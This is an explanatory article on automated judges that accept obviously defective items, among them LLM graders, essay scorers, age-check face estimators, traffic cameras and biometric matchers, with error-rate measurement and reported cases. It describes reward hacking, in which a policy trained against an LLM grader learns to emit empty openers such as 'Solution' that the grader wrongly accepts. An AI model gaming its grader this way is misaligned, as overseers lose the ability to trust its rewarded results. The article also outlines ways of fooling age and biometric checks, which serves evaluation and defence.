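# When automated judges accept what any human would reject

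## What automated judges do and how their wrong acceptances are measured

An automated judge is a program or model that accepts or rejects an item in place of a person. Such judges mark answers, compare fingerprints, estimate ages and sort email, and some of them accept things that almost anyone would reject. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from school arithmetic. Ali has 21 dollars, Leila gives him half of her 100 dollars, and the question is how much Ali has now. A language model acting as grader received the question, the reference answer of 71 and a response consisting only of the word "Solution", and it marked the response correct.

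In the tests that Zhao and colleagues later ran, the prompt told general-purpose graders to compare the final answer with the reference, and to output NO if the solution was unclear, incomplete or ambiguous. A person could follow the same instructions in a second or two, so vague instructions do not explain the wrong acceptances.

### Kinds of judge

Judges differ in what they take as input and in what their acceptance means. A rule-based answer checker extracts the final answer from a response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a reference by string rules, numerical tolerance or symbolic algebra. It accepts the answer if the two are equal under its rules, regardless of the working. Hand-written rules tend to miss equivalent forms. Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Accuracy to Robustness* that such a checker may reject "180 minutes" when the reference is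 "3 hours".

A test suite runs a program on a fixed set of inputs and accepts it if every output is as expected. Acceptance therefore covers only the inputs that someone thought to include. Proof checkers have a similar limit. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, notes that the proof checker Lean certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. Lean does not check whether that statement expresses the intended problem.

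A biometric matcher works on a reduced description of a face or finger. *Best Practices in Testing and Reporting Performance of Biometric Devices* (Mansfield and Wayman, 2002) describes how a sensor captures a sample and software extracts its features, which for a fingerprint are the coordinates of its minutiae (the points where ridges end or fork). The matcher then scores how similar these features are to a stored template, and declares a match if the score passes a threshold. What the system accepts is the user's claim, which is usually "I am this enrolled person". In a benefits system open only to newcomers, the claim is "I am not yet enrolled", and the system accepts it when no template matches. Many systems add a liveness check, which accepts a sample if it seems to come from a live person rather than a photo, screen or mask, but does not establish who that person is.

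A spam filter checks a message's text, links and sender data, and accepts the message by letting it through. Filter engineers call it a false positive when the filter blocks a legitimate message, but in papers on graders, the term means a bad answer marked correct. The term "false accept" avoids this confusion. For a filter, it means a spam message that reaches the inbox.

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, which serves as the training signal for another model. It has no built-in pass mark, so it counts as accepting a bad response only if the response scores above a chosen threshold or outscores a good one. A language-model grader returns a verdict. It is a language model with marking instructions, sometimes with extra training for the job, and its input is a single text containing the question, the response and often a reference answer. Zhao and colleagues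 write it as a function J(q, a\*, o) → {YES, NO}, where q is the question, a\* the reference and o the response. A grader whose YES is used as a reward also serves as a reward model, which is why these graders are also called generative reward models.

### False accepts and false rejects

A false accept is an item that the judge passes although it should fail; a false reject is an item that the judge fails although it should pass. Suppose a rule-based checker marks 1,000 answers, half of them correct:

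| | Judge accepts | Judge rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 430 | 70 (false rejects) | 500 |
| Wrong answers | 3 (false accepts) | 497 | 500 |

The false-accept rate is 3 out of 500, or 0.6%, and the false-reject rate is 70 out of 500, or 14%. The counts are hypothetical, but their proportions follow what Huang and colleagues measured for real checkers of mathematical answers. On average, those checkers accepted 86% of the correct answers, and more than 99% of the answers they accepted were correct.

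That last figure, precision, has a different denominator from the false-accept rate and depends on the share of items that are bad. If the same checker grades 10,000 answers of which only 100 are correct, it will accept 86 right answers and about 59 wrong ones. About 41% of the answers it accepts will be wrong, even though its false-accept rate is unchanged.

Language-model graders often accept wrong answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison on MATH-500, a set of competition-style problems, in which a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false rejects and no false accepts, while a language-model verifier produced 16.2% false rejects and 33.6% false accepts. If a judge computes a score, its owner can move the threshold to reduce one kind of error, but this increases the other. A judge that rejects everything makes no false accepts. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for login and identity checks,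 therefore requires laboratories to measure both rates at the same threshold for certification (*FIDO Biometrics Requirements*, 2025). At the stricter level for remote face checks, the limit on false accepts is 1 in 3,000. The limit on false rejects is 5 or 7 in 100, depending on how the system obtains the reference photo.

### Obvious defects

An obvious defect is one that nearly all untrained people would notice within seconds when shown the item and the task. A false accept can also involve a defect that is harder to notice. For example, two fingerprints from different people can look alike to anyone without forensic training, and a program that fails on one rare input may look correct to its own author.

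The claim that any human would reject an item can be tested. An experimenter could recruit a panel without special training, show each member the item and the task for, say, ten seconds, and ask for a verdict. The panel should also see sound items, since people who expect trickery may reject everything. The defect might count as obvious if at least 95% of the panel reject the bad item and a similar share pass the sound ones. The experimenter can choose other numbers but must fix them beforehand. The panel must also have the material that a human reviewer in the judge's place would have. For example, anyone who can see that the reference answer is 71 can tell that 72 is wrong, but few people could work that out for an Olympiad problem without the reference.

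*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) set a precedent for using human agreement to decide when a classifier is wrong. It proposed a contest in which attackers try to make image classifiers confuse birds with bicycles. Several people label each image as a bird, a bicycle or "ambiguous / not obvious", and an attack succeeds only if they all agree on what the image shows while the classifier confidently gives the other label. Requiring unanimity works for a small panel but is too strict for a large one. If each member independently gives the expected answer 98% of the time, a panel of five will all give it in about 90% of cases, but a panel of fifty in only about 36%. It is therefore better to require that a fixed share of the panel agree.

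Other defects can be found only with relevant knowledge or a long check. In a study by Zhao and colleagues, five of the authors, all with a doctoral-level background, marked 500 model answers. They went through the responses step by step, could look up facts with a search engine, and settled each verdict by majority vote. A grader that gets such an item wrong has made an error, but an ordinary reader would be unlikely to catch it.

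### Average rate and worst case

The average false-accept rate is the share of bad items in an ordinary test sample that a judge accepts. In biometrics, the sample consists of other people's faces or fingers, presented without any attempt to deceive. The FIDO Alliance warns that this rate gives no information about how a system behaves under a dedicated attack.

Une, Otsuka and Imai (2007), in *Wolf Attack Probability*, proposed a measure for that situation. A wolf, in the vocabulary of the field, is an input that falsely matches the templates of several people. Let H be the set of inputs taken from human samples, A the set of all possible inputs, artefacts included, and T the set of templates taken from people. Then the false-accept rate (FAR) and the wolf attack probability (WAP) are:

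FAR = mean over s in H of ( mean over t in T of Pr[match(s, t) = accept] )

WAP = maximum over s in A of ( mean over t in T of Pr[match(s, t) = accept] )

The inner mean, which is the same in both lines, is the fraction of people's templates that accept a given input. FAR is the average of this fraction over ordinary inputs, while WAP is its largest value over inputs of any kind. Since H is a subset of A, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, FAR is never greater than WAP.

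A matching system can accept a specially constructed input far more often than a random one. Une and colleagues used a standard model of fingerprint matching with 400 possible sites for minutiae and four possible ridge directions. Each template has 40 minutiae, of which 25 must agree. A random print with 40 minutiae is accepted with a probability of about 2⁻¹¹¹. A synthetic print with a minutia at all 400 sites matches every template on location, so only the directions are left to chance, and the probability rises to about 2⁻²¹, or one in two million. If only 10 minutiae must agree, the synthetic print succeeds more than half the time. For the matching step of one finger-vein system, they also constructed an input that matches every template at any threshold.

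For other judges, worst-case acceptance is likewise the highest rate at which any single input is accepted across cases where it should fail. Suppose a grader is tested on 10,000 wrong answers from an ordinary model. 9,999 are real attempts, and the grader accepts 0.5% of them, or about 50. The other is a single colon, which the grader accepts for 90% of all questions. The average false-accept rate is (50 + 0.9) / 10,000, or 0.51%, so the grader would pass any test that limits this average to 1%. Its worst-case acceptance is at least 90%, but the colon is so rare in the sample that it adds less than 0.01 percentage points to the average.

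A sample is enough to estimate an average, but finding the maximum over all possible inputs takes a search, unless the maximum can be derived mathematically, as in the fingerprint model. A search yields only the worst input found so far, which is why the worst-case rate is given as "at least" some value. Certification falls between an average and a maximum. For remote face checks, the FIDO Alliance prescribes tests with fourteen types of fake and limits acceptance to 4% over all types and 7% for each type, so that a low average can't mask a weakness to one type.

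### The verdict as a reward

In reinforcement learning with an automated judge, the model being trained, called the policy, writes several responses to a question. The judge marks each response YES or NO, which becomes a reward of 1 or 0. The training algorithm then compares each response with the others in its group. In Group Relative Policy Optimization, a widely used method, this comparison gives each response an advantage, which is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If one response in four receives a reward of 1, its advantage is about 1.7 and each of the others has an advantage of about −0.6. The algorithm then adjusts the policy to make responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If all the responses in a group receive the same reward, the policy learns nothing from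 that group.

This loop does not distinguish a deserved reward from a false accept. As Gupta and Joshi observe, the method amplifies whatever the judge accepts. Random errors mostly slow learning down. They scale the signal by 1 minus the false-accept rate minus the false-reject rate, which is 0.854 for the checker in the table. An error that depends on a pattern in the response is more dangerous, because the policy can learn to produce the pattern. Its exposure is how often the policy produces the pattern multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. For the colon above, exposure starts at 0.0001 × 0.9, or 0.009%. Once half of all responses are colons, exposure is 45%, and the low average error rate from before training no longer applies. Zhao and colleagues found "Solution" this way, in a training run whose policy had begun writing such openers instead of answers.

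### What each kind of evidence can establish

A case report shows that a failure happened in real use, but not how often such failures happen. News that an age check admitted a child, for example, doesn't tell us how many children it turned away, and reporters pick the striking cases. Failures can also be measured through planned field tests, but Mansfield and Wayman note that it is hard to establish who was really presenting themselves to a working system, and that the results generally do not repeat elsewhere.

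In laboratory tests, the number of attempts is known, so testers can calculate the rate of wrong acceptances. Some tests run competing algorithms on one fixed database and can be repeated exactly, while others try a complete system in a simulated application. Both kinds give rates only for the versions and attacks tested, and neither measures how often people try those attacks outside the laboratory. Even zero false accepts in 300 independent trials is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate of 1%.

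Training experiments test whether a policy will find and exploit a weakness. Huang and colleagues trained policies against several verifiers and found that some that were more accurate on fixed answers were easier to exploit, which accuracy on those answers could not have revealed. But the evidence is narrow. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that train a policy, 44 use a Qwen model, and several central results rest on a single random seed or a single pairing of policy and judge.

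An audit examines the judge's own materials, such as its tests, reference answers or formal statements. An auditor can prove that a test suite is defective by producing a wrong program that passes it. This does not show that any model writes that program, or that the defect changed an outcome. Gupta and Joshi cite a case in which leaky programming tests inflated the reward during training while accuracy on held-out problems did not change.

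Agreement studies compare a judge's verdicts with people's on the same items, often using Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. These studies estimate a judge's average behaviour on the kind of item sampled, and ordinary samples contain few blank or absurd answers. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a model from 2024, reached a kappa of 0.88 with Zhao and colleagues' human markers, yet accepted the same meaningless response for 90.9% of the questions in a benchmark. Agreement on ordinary answers also cannot show that people would have rejected the absurd ones. Showing that requires a panel of people to judge the same items the automated judge wrongly accepted.

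## Reported failures of age checks, essay graders and traffic cameras

Nobody showed the best-known failures of systems in use to a panel of people. In most cases the photograph, essay or list of keywords survives, so readers can judge it for themselves. It is harder to establish who confirmed the failure, what exactly the automated judge got wrong, and how often similar failures go unreported.

### A game character passes as an adult

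The child-safety duties of the UK's Online Safety Act came into force on 25 July 2025. Discord, a chat platform, and Reddit, a discussion site, began checking the ages of British users who wanted to see adult material. Both offered facial age estimation, in which a model estimates the user's age from a video of their face and the service accepts anyone whose estimate is high enough.

The same day, X user Dany Sterkhov reported passing Discord's check with the face of Sam Bridges, the main character of the video game Death Stranding. PC Gamer's *Brits can get around Discord's age verification* then described a test that took about thirty seconds and worked even though the character was wearing an otter cap. In The Verge's *Reddit and Discord’s UK age verification can be defeated*, Warren passed the checks of both Discord and Reddit within seconds by pointing a phone at a monitor. The same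 face failed at Bluesky, a social network that used a different supplier, Yoti.

As a safeguard, software from Discord's supplier, k-ID, required users to open and close their mouths, which a face on a magazine cover cannot do. But the game lets players change the character's expression, so they could make the character do the same. Reddit's supplier, Persona, required the head to move, and players can control that too. Both checks tested whether the face moved on request, which any animated face can do if someone controls it. To reject the game character, a check has to look for signs that the camera is pointed at a screen.

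Anyone in the room would have seen a phone aimed at a monitor. A reviewer who saw only the camera's picture might not have noticed the problem, because the character on the screen is a detailed likeness of the actor Norman Reedus. The testers were adults, so the verdict "adult" happened to be true of the person holding the phone, but their test showed that the verdict did not depend on that person.

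Discord and Reddit did not immediately respond to questions, according to Gizmodo's *‘Death Stranding’ Is Helping UK Users Bypass Age Verification Laws*. Persona's head of fraud told The Verge that the company had blocked "well over 99% of these attempts". The statement did not include the number of attempts or the share of people who were blocked, which could be lower because someone who fails can try again.

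In February 2026 Discord postponed the worldwide launch of its age checks and tightened its rules for suppliers. The digital-rights group EFF (2026) reported that facial age estimation now had to run entirely on the user's device, and that Discord said the supplier Persona "did not meet that bar". This rule protects privacy but does not make it easier to detect a screen held up to the camera. Salivio (2026) reported in *Incode launches on-device age checks for platforms* that by July 2026 Discord was testing a product that combines on-device age estimation with a liveness check.

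The suppliers' trade body, the Age Verification Providers Association (AVPA), told the regulator, Ofcom, that such attacks typically succeed only where a service has disabled or weakened its safeguards. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) gives this some support, since two of the four dating services it examined had no liveness check when they answered Ofcom's questions. Ofcom also fined a Belize-registered operator of pornography sites £1 million, and Biometric Update reported that the operator's face check had no liveness check either. But missing safeguards cannot be the whole explanation, because the checks on Discord and Reddit both tested for movement and still accepted the game character.

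### The drawn-on moustache

In May 2026 news outlets reported that British children were passing face checks with drawn-on moustaches. Euronews (2026) wrote that a third of children had bypassed age checks, "some by drawing fake moustaches on their faces". The source is *The Online Safety Act*, a study in which the online-safety organisation Internet Matters combined a survey with seven focus groups. A mother said in the study that she had caught her 12-year-old son drawing a moustache on his face with an eyebrow pencil, and that the check then verified him as 15.

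The mother is the only witness, and the published quotation does not include the platform's name. A person would have seen a 12-year-old boy with pencil on his lip. An estimate of 15 would get him past the minimum age of 13 that many social networks set, but not past a check for adult material.

The survey did not measure how many children drew on facial hair to get past age checks. Internet Matters' summary made this unclear by saying that 32% of children had bypassed checks by methods "like entering a fake birthday or even drawing on facial hair". In its *Response to Internet Matters report*, the trade body AVPA says Internet Matters confirmed, when asked, that the facial hair came only from the focus groups. The survey's figures were 13% for a false date of birth, 9% for someone else's login, 8% for someone else's device and 7% for a virtual private network, which hides the user's location.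 AVPA represents companies that sell age checks, but its correction on this point is sound.

Children interviewed for *From Phreaking to Sneaking* (2026) described other people wearing red lipstick or a Santa beard to pass age checks. A boy of 16 said that he had put his own face in front of the camera when Snapchat asked his little sister to verify her age. His method probably works better than a fake beard, but it involves no obvious defect in the check, because the face was older and a human reviewer watching the video would have accepted it too.

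A later survey commissioned by the UK government, BMG Research's *Children's circumvention behaviours online* (2026), gives a rough idea of scale. It covered 2,299 children aged 11 to 17 in May 2026. Of these, 39% said they had got round an age check, mostly by simple means such as a false birth date. Posing as someone else had worked for 24% of all the children, and 6% of that group, or about 1.4% of all the children, had used altered images or disguises. Only 26% had ever met a facial age check, so on these answers at most about one in eighteen of those children got past a check with an altered image or a disguise. The estimate rests on about 35 respondents and leaves out everyone whose disguise failed, so it is not a false-accept rate.

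Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) have since tested whether a drawn-on beard can fool an age check. In *Face Age Verification Vulnerabilities Under Simple Appearance Manipulations*, they added simulated stubble, moustaches, eye make-up and lipstick to photographs from three datasets and ran seven models on them. They counted the under-age faces that a model rejected in the original photograph but accepted in the altered one. Stubble had the largest effect, reversing up to 61% of the correct rejections, and 20.8% on average, according to Biometric Update's *Basic visual manipulations can fool some FAE, but there’s a solution*. The researchers attribute this to the training photographs, in which beards and make-up go together with adulthood, so a model can learn to rely on them in place of age.

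This makes the mother's story plausible but does not confirm it. The researchers tested the age models alone and leave open whether the errors would persist in a full system that also uses other signals. They also found that training a small additional classifier on the models' internal features made the verdicts more robust.

AVPA replied that a drawn moustache should not defeat credible liveness detection. But a boy with a pencilled moustache is a live person, so a check that looks only for a live person should accept him. Ofcom also urges services to use a "challenge age", which fits the problem better. This pass mark is set above the legal age so that an estimate a few years too high does not let a child through.

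### Meaningless essays with high marks

Essay graders failed in a similar way a decade earlier. Les Perelman, a retired writing teacher from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a program called BABEL (Basic Automatic BS Essay Language Generator), which writes an essay of grammatical but meaningless sentences in less than two seconds. Engadget (2014) quotes one of these sentences: "Privateness has not been and undoubtedly never will be lauded, precarious, and decent." It reports that such essays could score 90% or better on automated tests.

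One of the graders was e-rater, from Educational Testing Service (ETS), which runs the GRE, an entrance test for graduate schools. Perelman's *BABEL Generator* includes GRE questions, the generated essays and e-rater's responses, so readers can see what the program rewarded. The GRE then required two essays, one arguing a position and one analysing someone else's argument. Perelman concluded from the scores that e-rater treated the two tasks almost identically.

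In *The BABEL Generator and E-Rater*, Perelman attributes the high marks to what such programs measure. They score numerical proxies for good writing, such as word length and the rate of grammatical errors, which tend to track quality in ordinary essays. BABEL's essays do well on these measures but contain no argument, as a reader notices by the end of the first sentence.

ETS did not dispute the weakness. In *Developing an e-rater Advisory to Detect Babel-generated Essays* (2018), its researchers Cahill, Chodorow and Flor described a filter they had built to flag BABEL's output, and reported that it did not adversely affect a large set of essays written in good faith. They added that BABEL was only one way of gaming a grader and that developers should widen what their systems measure. ETS received a patent on the detector in December 2023. In a commentary published by NEPC, an education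 policy centre at the University of Colorado, a critic objected that ETS had set out to catch the people exposing the fault when it should have fixed the grader. The objection has force because a filter trained on one generator's nonsense may miss other kinds.

On the GRE, a human reader scores each essay alongside e-rater, so a BABEL essay would also have to fool a person. If the two scores differ by more than a set amount, ETS brings in a second human reader. Perelman's demonstration is therefore evidence against using e-rater alone, but much weaker evidence against the GRE.

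Defenders of automated marking also argue that people who submit gibberish are not making a good-faith effort to answer, a point the education blog Curmudgucation (2020) reports in order to attack. On this view, candidates write such essays so rarely that the grader's weakness hardly matters. That may be true for someone who sits an examination once and sees the mark weeks later, but it fails for a pupil who gets marks for one assignment after another and can adjust to them.

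### Keyword lists on Edgenuity

Edgenuity sold online courses to American schools, and more than 20,000 schools were using them six months into the pandemic, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*. Software marked the short-answer questions. In September 2020, The Verge reported that Dana Simmons's son had received 50 out of 100 for his first short-answer homework. Simmons looked at the model answers the platform revealed afterwards and guessed that the software was searching for keywords.

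From then on the boy wrote two full sentences followed by a string of loosely relevant words. For a question about the advantages of Constantinople's location, the words were wealth, caravan, ship, India, China and Middle East, according to an extract that Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams* reprints. Simmons wrote in a post that The Independent quotes that he went "from an F to an A+ without learning a thing" and now got 100% on every assignment.

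Simmons had guessed correctly. A reader on Techdirt quoted the scoring rule from the company's website. On some questions, an answer with no keywords earned 0% and an answer with at least one earned 100%, so a one-word answer could earn as much as a thoughtful paragraph. On others, the percentage depended on the number of keywords.

The boy's homework is an imperfect example of an obvious defect, because its first two sentences may have answered the question. Other pupils provide a better example. They found that copying the question into the answer box earned full marks, although anyone can see that a repeated question is not an answer.

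Edgenuity replied that its algorithms were not meant to "supplant" marking by teachers. But it left each teacher to decide whether to check the software's scores, whereas ETS made a human score part of the GRE's grading procedure. If the boy did keep 100% on every assignment, no teacher overruled the software. Short answers were a small part of pupils' work, which limited the damage but may also have led teachers to pay them less attention.

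A grader built on a language model does not need a keyword list, but it can still accept empty answers. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues' grader marked the word "Solution" correct, an answer that contains even less than a copied question.

### A pedestrian's shirt read as a number plate

In 2021 David and Paula Knight, of Surrey, received a fine for driving in a bus lane in Bath, 120 miles from their home. The photograph enclosed with the notice showed only a woman walking in the bus lane in a top with the word "KNITTER" on it (Shah, 2021, *Couple fined after bus lane camera photographs text on woman's top*).

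The Knights' van has the personalised plate KN19 TER, which differs from the word on the woman's shirt, "KNITTER", only in having "19" in place of "IT". A capital I looks much like a 1, and the strap of her bag covered part of the word, which apparently made the rest close enough to match. The software had to decide which registered vehicle was in the lane, and it chose the Knights' van although there was no van in the picture.

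The council agreed to cancel the fine, according to PetaPixel's *Traffic Camera Mistakes Woman for Car, Issues Ticket to Car Owner* (2021). Reports disagree on the date of the incident and the size of the fine. The Drive's *Driver Fined After Traffic Camera Thinks Pedestrian’s Shirt Is a License Plate* dates the incident to June, citing officials in Bath, while The Independent's *Couple given driving ticket after CCTV mistakes woman's shirt for number plate* gives 29 July. One report gives the fine as £60 and others as £90, probably because it had gone up in the meantime.

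The software may not have been solely at fault. Elsewhere in England, Middlesbrough Council says that enforcement staff check the recordings from its bus-lane camera. If Bath had such a check in 2021, a member of staff also let the photograph through. Despite the error, Bath & North East Somerset Council later announced in *Camera enforcement for existing traffic restrictions* (2026) that number-plate cameras would start to enforce turning bans and weight limits at further sites from 24 August 2026.

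### Why these cases give no rate

The evidence is strongest for the failures that someone other than the first witness could check. Two newsrooms repeated the game-character test, ETS researchers treated BABEL as a real weakness, and the council's photograph shows the pedestrian. The only evidence for the moustache case is one mother's account.

Ofcom counted more than 69 million completed age checks on 32 services between July and December 2025. The press stories about age checks accepting obvious fakes are compatible with a rate of one in a million checks or one in a thousand. The lower rate would have produced about 69 cases, easily enough to account for every story, and the higher rate about 69,000, nearly all of them unreported.

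People are also more likely to report a false accept when it harms them than when it benefits them. The Knights had good reason to complain because they received a bill, with the evidence attached. A child who gets past an age check or a pupil who gets an undeserved A benefits from keeping quiet. The number of reported cases therefore doesn't show which kind of judge fails more often.

The cases that reporters pick also tend to be funny. The drawn-on moustache made headlines, although the survey behind the story found that the common methods were false birth dates, borrowed logins and borrowed devices. If the camera in Bath had confused similar plates on two similar vans, the Knights would have been just as innocent, but the story would hardly have spread. Funny stories are also republished. PetaPixel took the Knights' story from the Daily Mail, and the entry in the AI Incident Database,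 a public collection of reported failures, repeats The Drive's account almost word for word. A count of articles or database entries would therefore include the same incident many times.

Publicity can change how often age checks are fooled. AVPA told Ofcom that social media posts had led to copycat attacks, but suppliers can also read those posts and tighten their software. A rate measured in the week of the first reports might therefore not have held a month later. In July 2026, a year after the game character passed, Ofcom wrote that it still lacked reliable evidence from large enough samples to determine how many children get around the checks.

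## Laboratory tests of biometric matchers and liveness checks

Laboratory tests can provide the error rates missing from press reports of fooled age checks, but they usually cover one program at a time. *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios* (2026) divides online identity systems into three programs: one examines the photographed identity document, one compares a selfie with the portrait on it, and one checks for imitations. A result for one program does not show whether the others would have caught the same fake.

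### How a matcher can accept something that is not a finger

Two photographs of the same finger differ in almost every pixel because lighting, pressure and position change. A matcher therefore compares only features that should stay the same. An object that isn't a finger gets the same score as a finger if it has the same features.

The finger-vein matcher that Une and colleagues analysed in 2007 is an extreme case. An infrared camera photographs the veins, and software turns the photograph into a black-and-white map of 240 by 180 pixels, then divides the map into 4,800 blocks of nine pixels each. A block with seven or more vein pixels is labelled "vein", a block with two or fewer is labelled "background", and any other block is labelled "ambiguous". The "ambiguous" label presumably makes the matcher less likely to reject the rightful owner, since the edge of a vein never falls in exactly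 the same place in two photographs.

The matcher then calculates a mismatch ratio:

R = (blocks where one map has vein and the other has background) / (vein blocks in the input + vein blocks in the stored record)

The matcher accepts an input if R, the number of conflicts divided by the total number of vein blocks in the stored and new maps, is at or below the threshold. In a hypothetical example, the stored record, a new map from its owner and a map from a stranger each have 1,000 vein blocks. The owner's new map conflicts with the record in 300 places, so R is 300/2,000, or 0.15. The stranger's map conflicts in 900 places, so R is 0.45. An ambiguous block never counts as a conflict, so if every block in an input is ambiguous, R is 0/1,000, or zero, and the matcher accepts the input.

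A blank vein map scores zero against every record in the database, which is better than the owner's score. The ratio counts contradictions between two maps, and there are none when one map contains no information. Because no threshold can be lower than zero, a stricter setting would reject the owner and still accept the blank map. A person comparing the two maps would see veins in the owner's and uniform grey in the other.

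Une and colleagues stress that they found this input only for the matching step, not for the whole system, in which a camera and extraction software come between the object and the matcher. It would also be easy to add a rule that rejects maps with too many ambiguous blocks. The designers of the fingerprint model that Une and colleagues reused had likewise said that a print with far too many minutiae would be easy to detect and reject. Une and colleagues replied that such a rule is an additional countermeasure, and that the strength of the matching algorithm should first be measured without it. This is reasonable for comparing algorithms, but anyone buying a complete system would want to count the countermeasure too. The research group later analysed an iris matcher in the same way and worked on matchers that resist such inputs, according to AIST's *Biometrics security*.

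Otsuka, Ohki and colleagues later tested the idea on a physical scanner in *Security evaluation of a finger vein authentication algorithm against wolf attack*. They built an infrared scanner to the published design, wrote their own version of the matcher, and presented an artificial object meant to make every block ambiguous. Noise and uneven light turned some blocks into vein or background, so the score was no longer zero and fell between the scores of genuine fingers and those of strangers' fingers.

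The team set the threshold at the equal error rate, where the matcher wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects owners, in this case 1.6% of the time. At that threshold, the object matched 51.6% of 280 stored images, about 32 times the rate for a stranger's finger. An attendant at the scanner would have seen someone present a manufactured object instead of a finger.

The 280 images came from only 70 fingers, and the team compared all of them with a single image of the object. The result therefore shows how many people one presentation can match, but not how reliably the object would work on repeated tries. The system was also experimental, with an accuracy that Otsuka and colleagues call moderate, and they describe no liveness check, so 51.6% is not an estimate of the rate for a commercial scanner. The experiment does establish that the weakness remains after the object's image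 passes through the camera and the extraction software, which the 2007 analysis had left open.

### Synthetic fingerprints that match many people

The sensor on a phone is too small to capture a whole fingertip, so the phone stores several partial prints during set-up and then accepts a finger that matches any of them. This is convenient for the owner, but each stored print gives a stranger's finger another chance to match.

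In *DeepMasterPrints* (2017), Bontrager, Roy and colleagues trained a neural network to generate fingerprint images, then searched its output for images that a commercial matcher, VeriFinger, accepted as matches for as many people as possible. Their dataset held 12 partial prints from each of 720 people. They used prints from 360 people for the search and tested the resulting images against prints from the other 360.

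The matcher's strictness is given by its false match rate, the chance that it accepts two prints from different fingers in a single comparison. If that rate is r and the 12 comparisons are independent, an ordinary stranger's print has a chance of 1 − (1 − r)¹² of matching at least one of them. The table sets this chance beside the results for the synthetic prints, with a different print for each setting:

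| False match rate | Ordinary stranger's print, calculated | Synthetic print, measured | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.12% | 1.11% (4 of 360 people) | 9 |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 22.5% (81 of 360) | 19 |
| 1% | 11.4% | 76.67% (276 of 360) | 7 |

The 12 partial prints come from the same finger and overlap, so the comparisons are not independent, but this can't explain the gap. However much they overlap, the chance of at least one match is never more than the sum of the 12 separate chances, which is 1.2% in the middle row and 12% in the last.

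Bontrager and colleagues regard 0.1% as a realistic setting. They think hardly any system would use 1%, and that 0.01% would be too inconvenient for genuine users. That last judgement matters because at 0.01% the best print matched only four people.

The prints were also much less effective against matchers that were not used in the search. At the 0.1% setting, a print in the style of a phone sensor matched 2.78% of people on Bozorth3 and 3.61% on Innovatrics, still two or three times the rate for an ordinary stranger. Another print, in the style of an inked impression, matched 23.06% on Bozorth3 but only 0.83% on Innovatrics, which is no better than chance. An attacker who does not know which matcher a phone uses would therefore have much less success than the headline figures suggest. These figures are for a single print, however. In earlier work, some of the same researchers tried five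 synthetic templates in turn and matched 30.69% of people at the 0.1% setting.

Unlike the grey vein map, these prints look real, with ridges in plausible patterns, and the matcher found around 20 minutiae in each. A layperson would not reject one on sight and could not tell that it matched 81 people. A DeepMasterPrint is therefore a false accept without an obvious defect, as is a face morph, which blends two people's portraits. The researchers also gave the matchers images of random noise, which anyone would reject, and the matchers found no minutiae in them. The team did not make a physical copy of a print and hold it to a phone, so the experiment tests the matcher and not the sensor.

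### What a liveness check adds

A liveness check, which engineers call presentation attack detection, is meant to distinguish a live face from a photograph of it. A passive check uses only the photo or video, while an active check requires the user to perform an action such as blinking or turning their head. Some devices add hardware, such as an infrared light or a depth sensor.

A liveness check makes a false accept when it misses an attack, and a false reject when it mistakes a live person for an imitation. Test reports call the rates of these errors APCER and BPCER, respectively. An airport gate handles crowds of honest travellers, so its operator will want few false rejects, while a bank will want few false accepts. To compare products fairly, testers fix one rate and report the other.

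An attack that the liveness check misses can still fail, because an impostor must also get past the matcher to enter someone else's account. A good photograph of the victim may well do that. A facial age check has no matcher, so once the liveness check has accepted the video-game face, the only remaining test is the age estimate.

### NIST's test of 82 algorithms

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the largest of these tests. Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023), in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, tested 82 passive algorithms from 45 developers on about 20,000 images of attacks and 21,000 of genuine people. They tested all 82 on detecting impersonation, in which someone poses as another person. NIST publicly described a type of attack only if several developers' algorithms could detect it well.

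The table shows the share of impersonation attacks each algorithm missed when allowed false alarms on 1% of genuine images. For the last column, the testers combined four algorithms by adding their scores.

| Imitation | Best algorithm | Tenth best | Four combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo or screen, with hands and frame visible | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Photo or screen, zoomed in | 0.5% | 6% | 0% |
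| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 42% | 0.6% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 47% | 0.4% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 59% | 10% |

The first row is the most relevant to obvious defects because its images typically show a person's hands holding up a printed photo or a tablet, with the edge of the paper or device in view. NIST did not show the images to a panel, but few people would probably mistake one for an ordinary selfie. Fourteen of the 82 algorithms missed 1% or less of these attacks, while 20 missed between 53% and 99.9%.

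NIST lists a further 15 algorithms as missing all of them, but some of these scores are due to the 1% limit on false alarms. For example, one algorithm failed to process 1.6% of the genuine images. NIST counts such failures as false alarms, so no threshold could bring the algorithm under the limit, although it can catch 99% of the attacks with about 2% false alarms. Even without these 15, about a quarter of the algorithms accepted most of the pictures in which the hands and the frame were visible.

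Zooming in until the hands and frame disappear makes attacks harder to detect, both for people and for most of the better algorithms. One algorithm that had caught every attack in the first row missed 22% of the zoomed versions. Another's miss rate rose from 1.6% to 60%. Both had probably come to rely on the surroundings of the face, which are a useful clue only when the attacker leaves them in the picture.

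No algorithm was best at everything. The one that went from 1.6% to 60% on zoomed photos was the best on undisclosed types 4 and 7, while another caught every silicone mask but missed 72% of type 7. Adding the scores of four algorithms helped so much because an imitation that gets past one often gets a high attack score from another. On type 1, the missed-attack rate fell from 7% for the best single algorithm to 0.4% for the four combined.

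The gain is probably somewhat overstated, because Ngan and colleagues chose the four algorithms from among the top performers on the same images. There was also no gain in a second task, in which the algorithms looked for people hiding their own identity. A different group of four missed 15% of the zoomed photos in that task, while the best single algorithm missed 6%.

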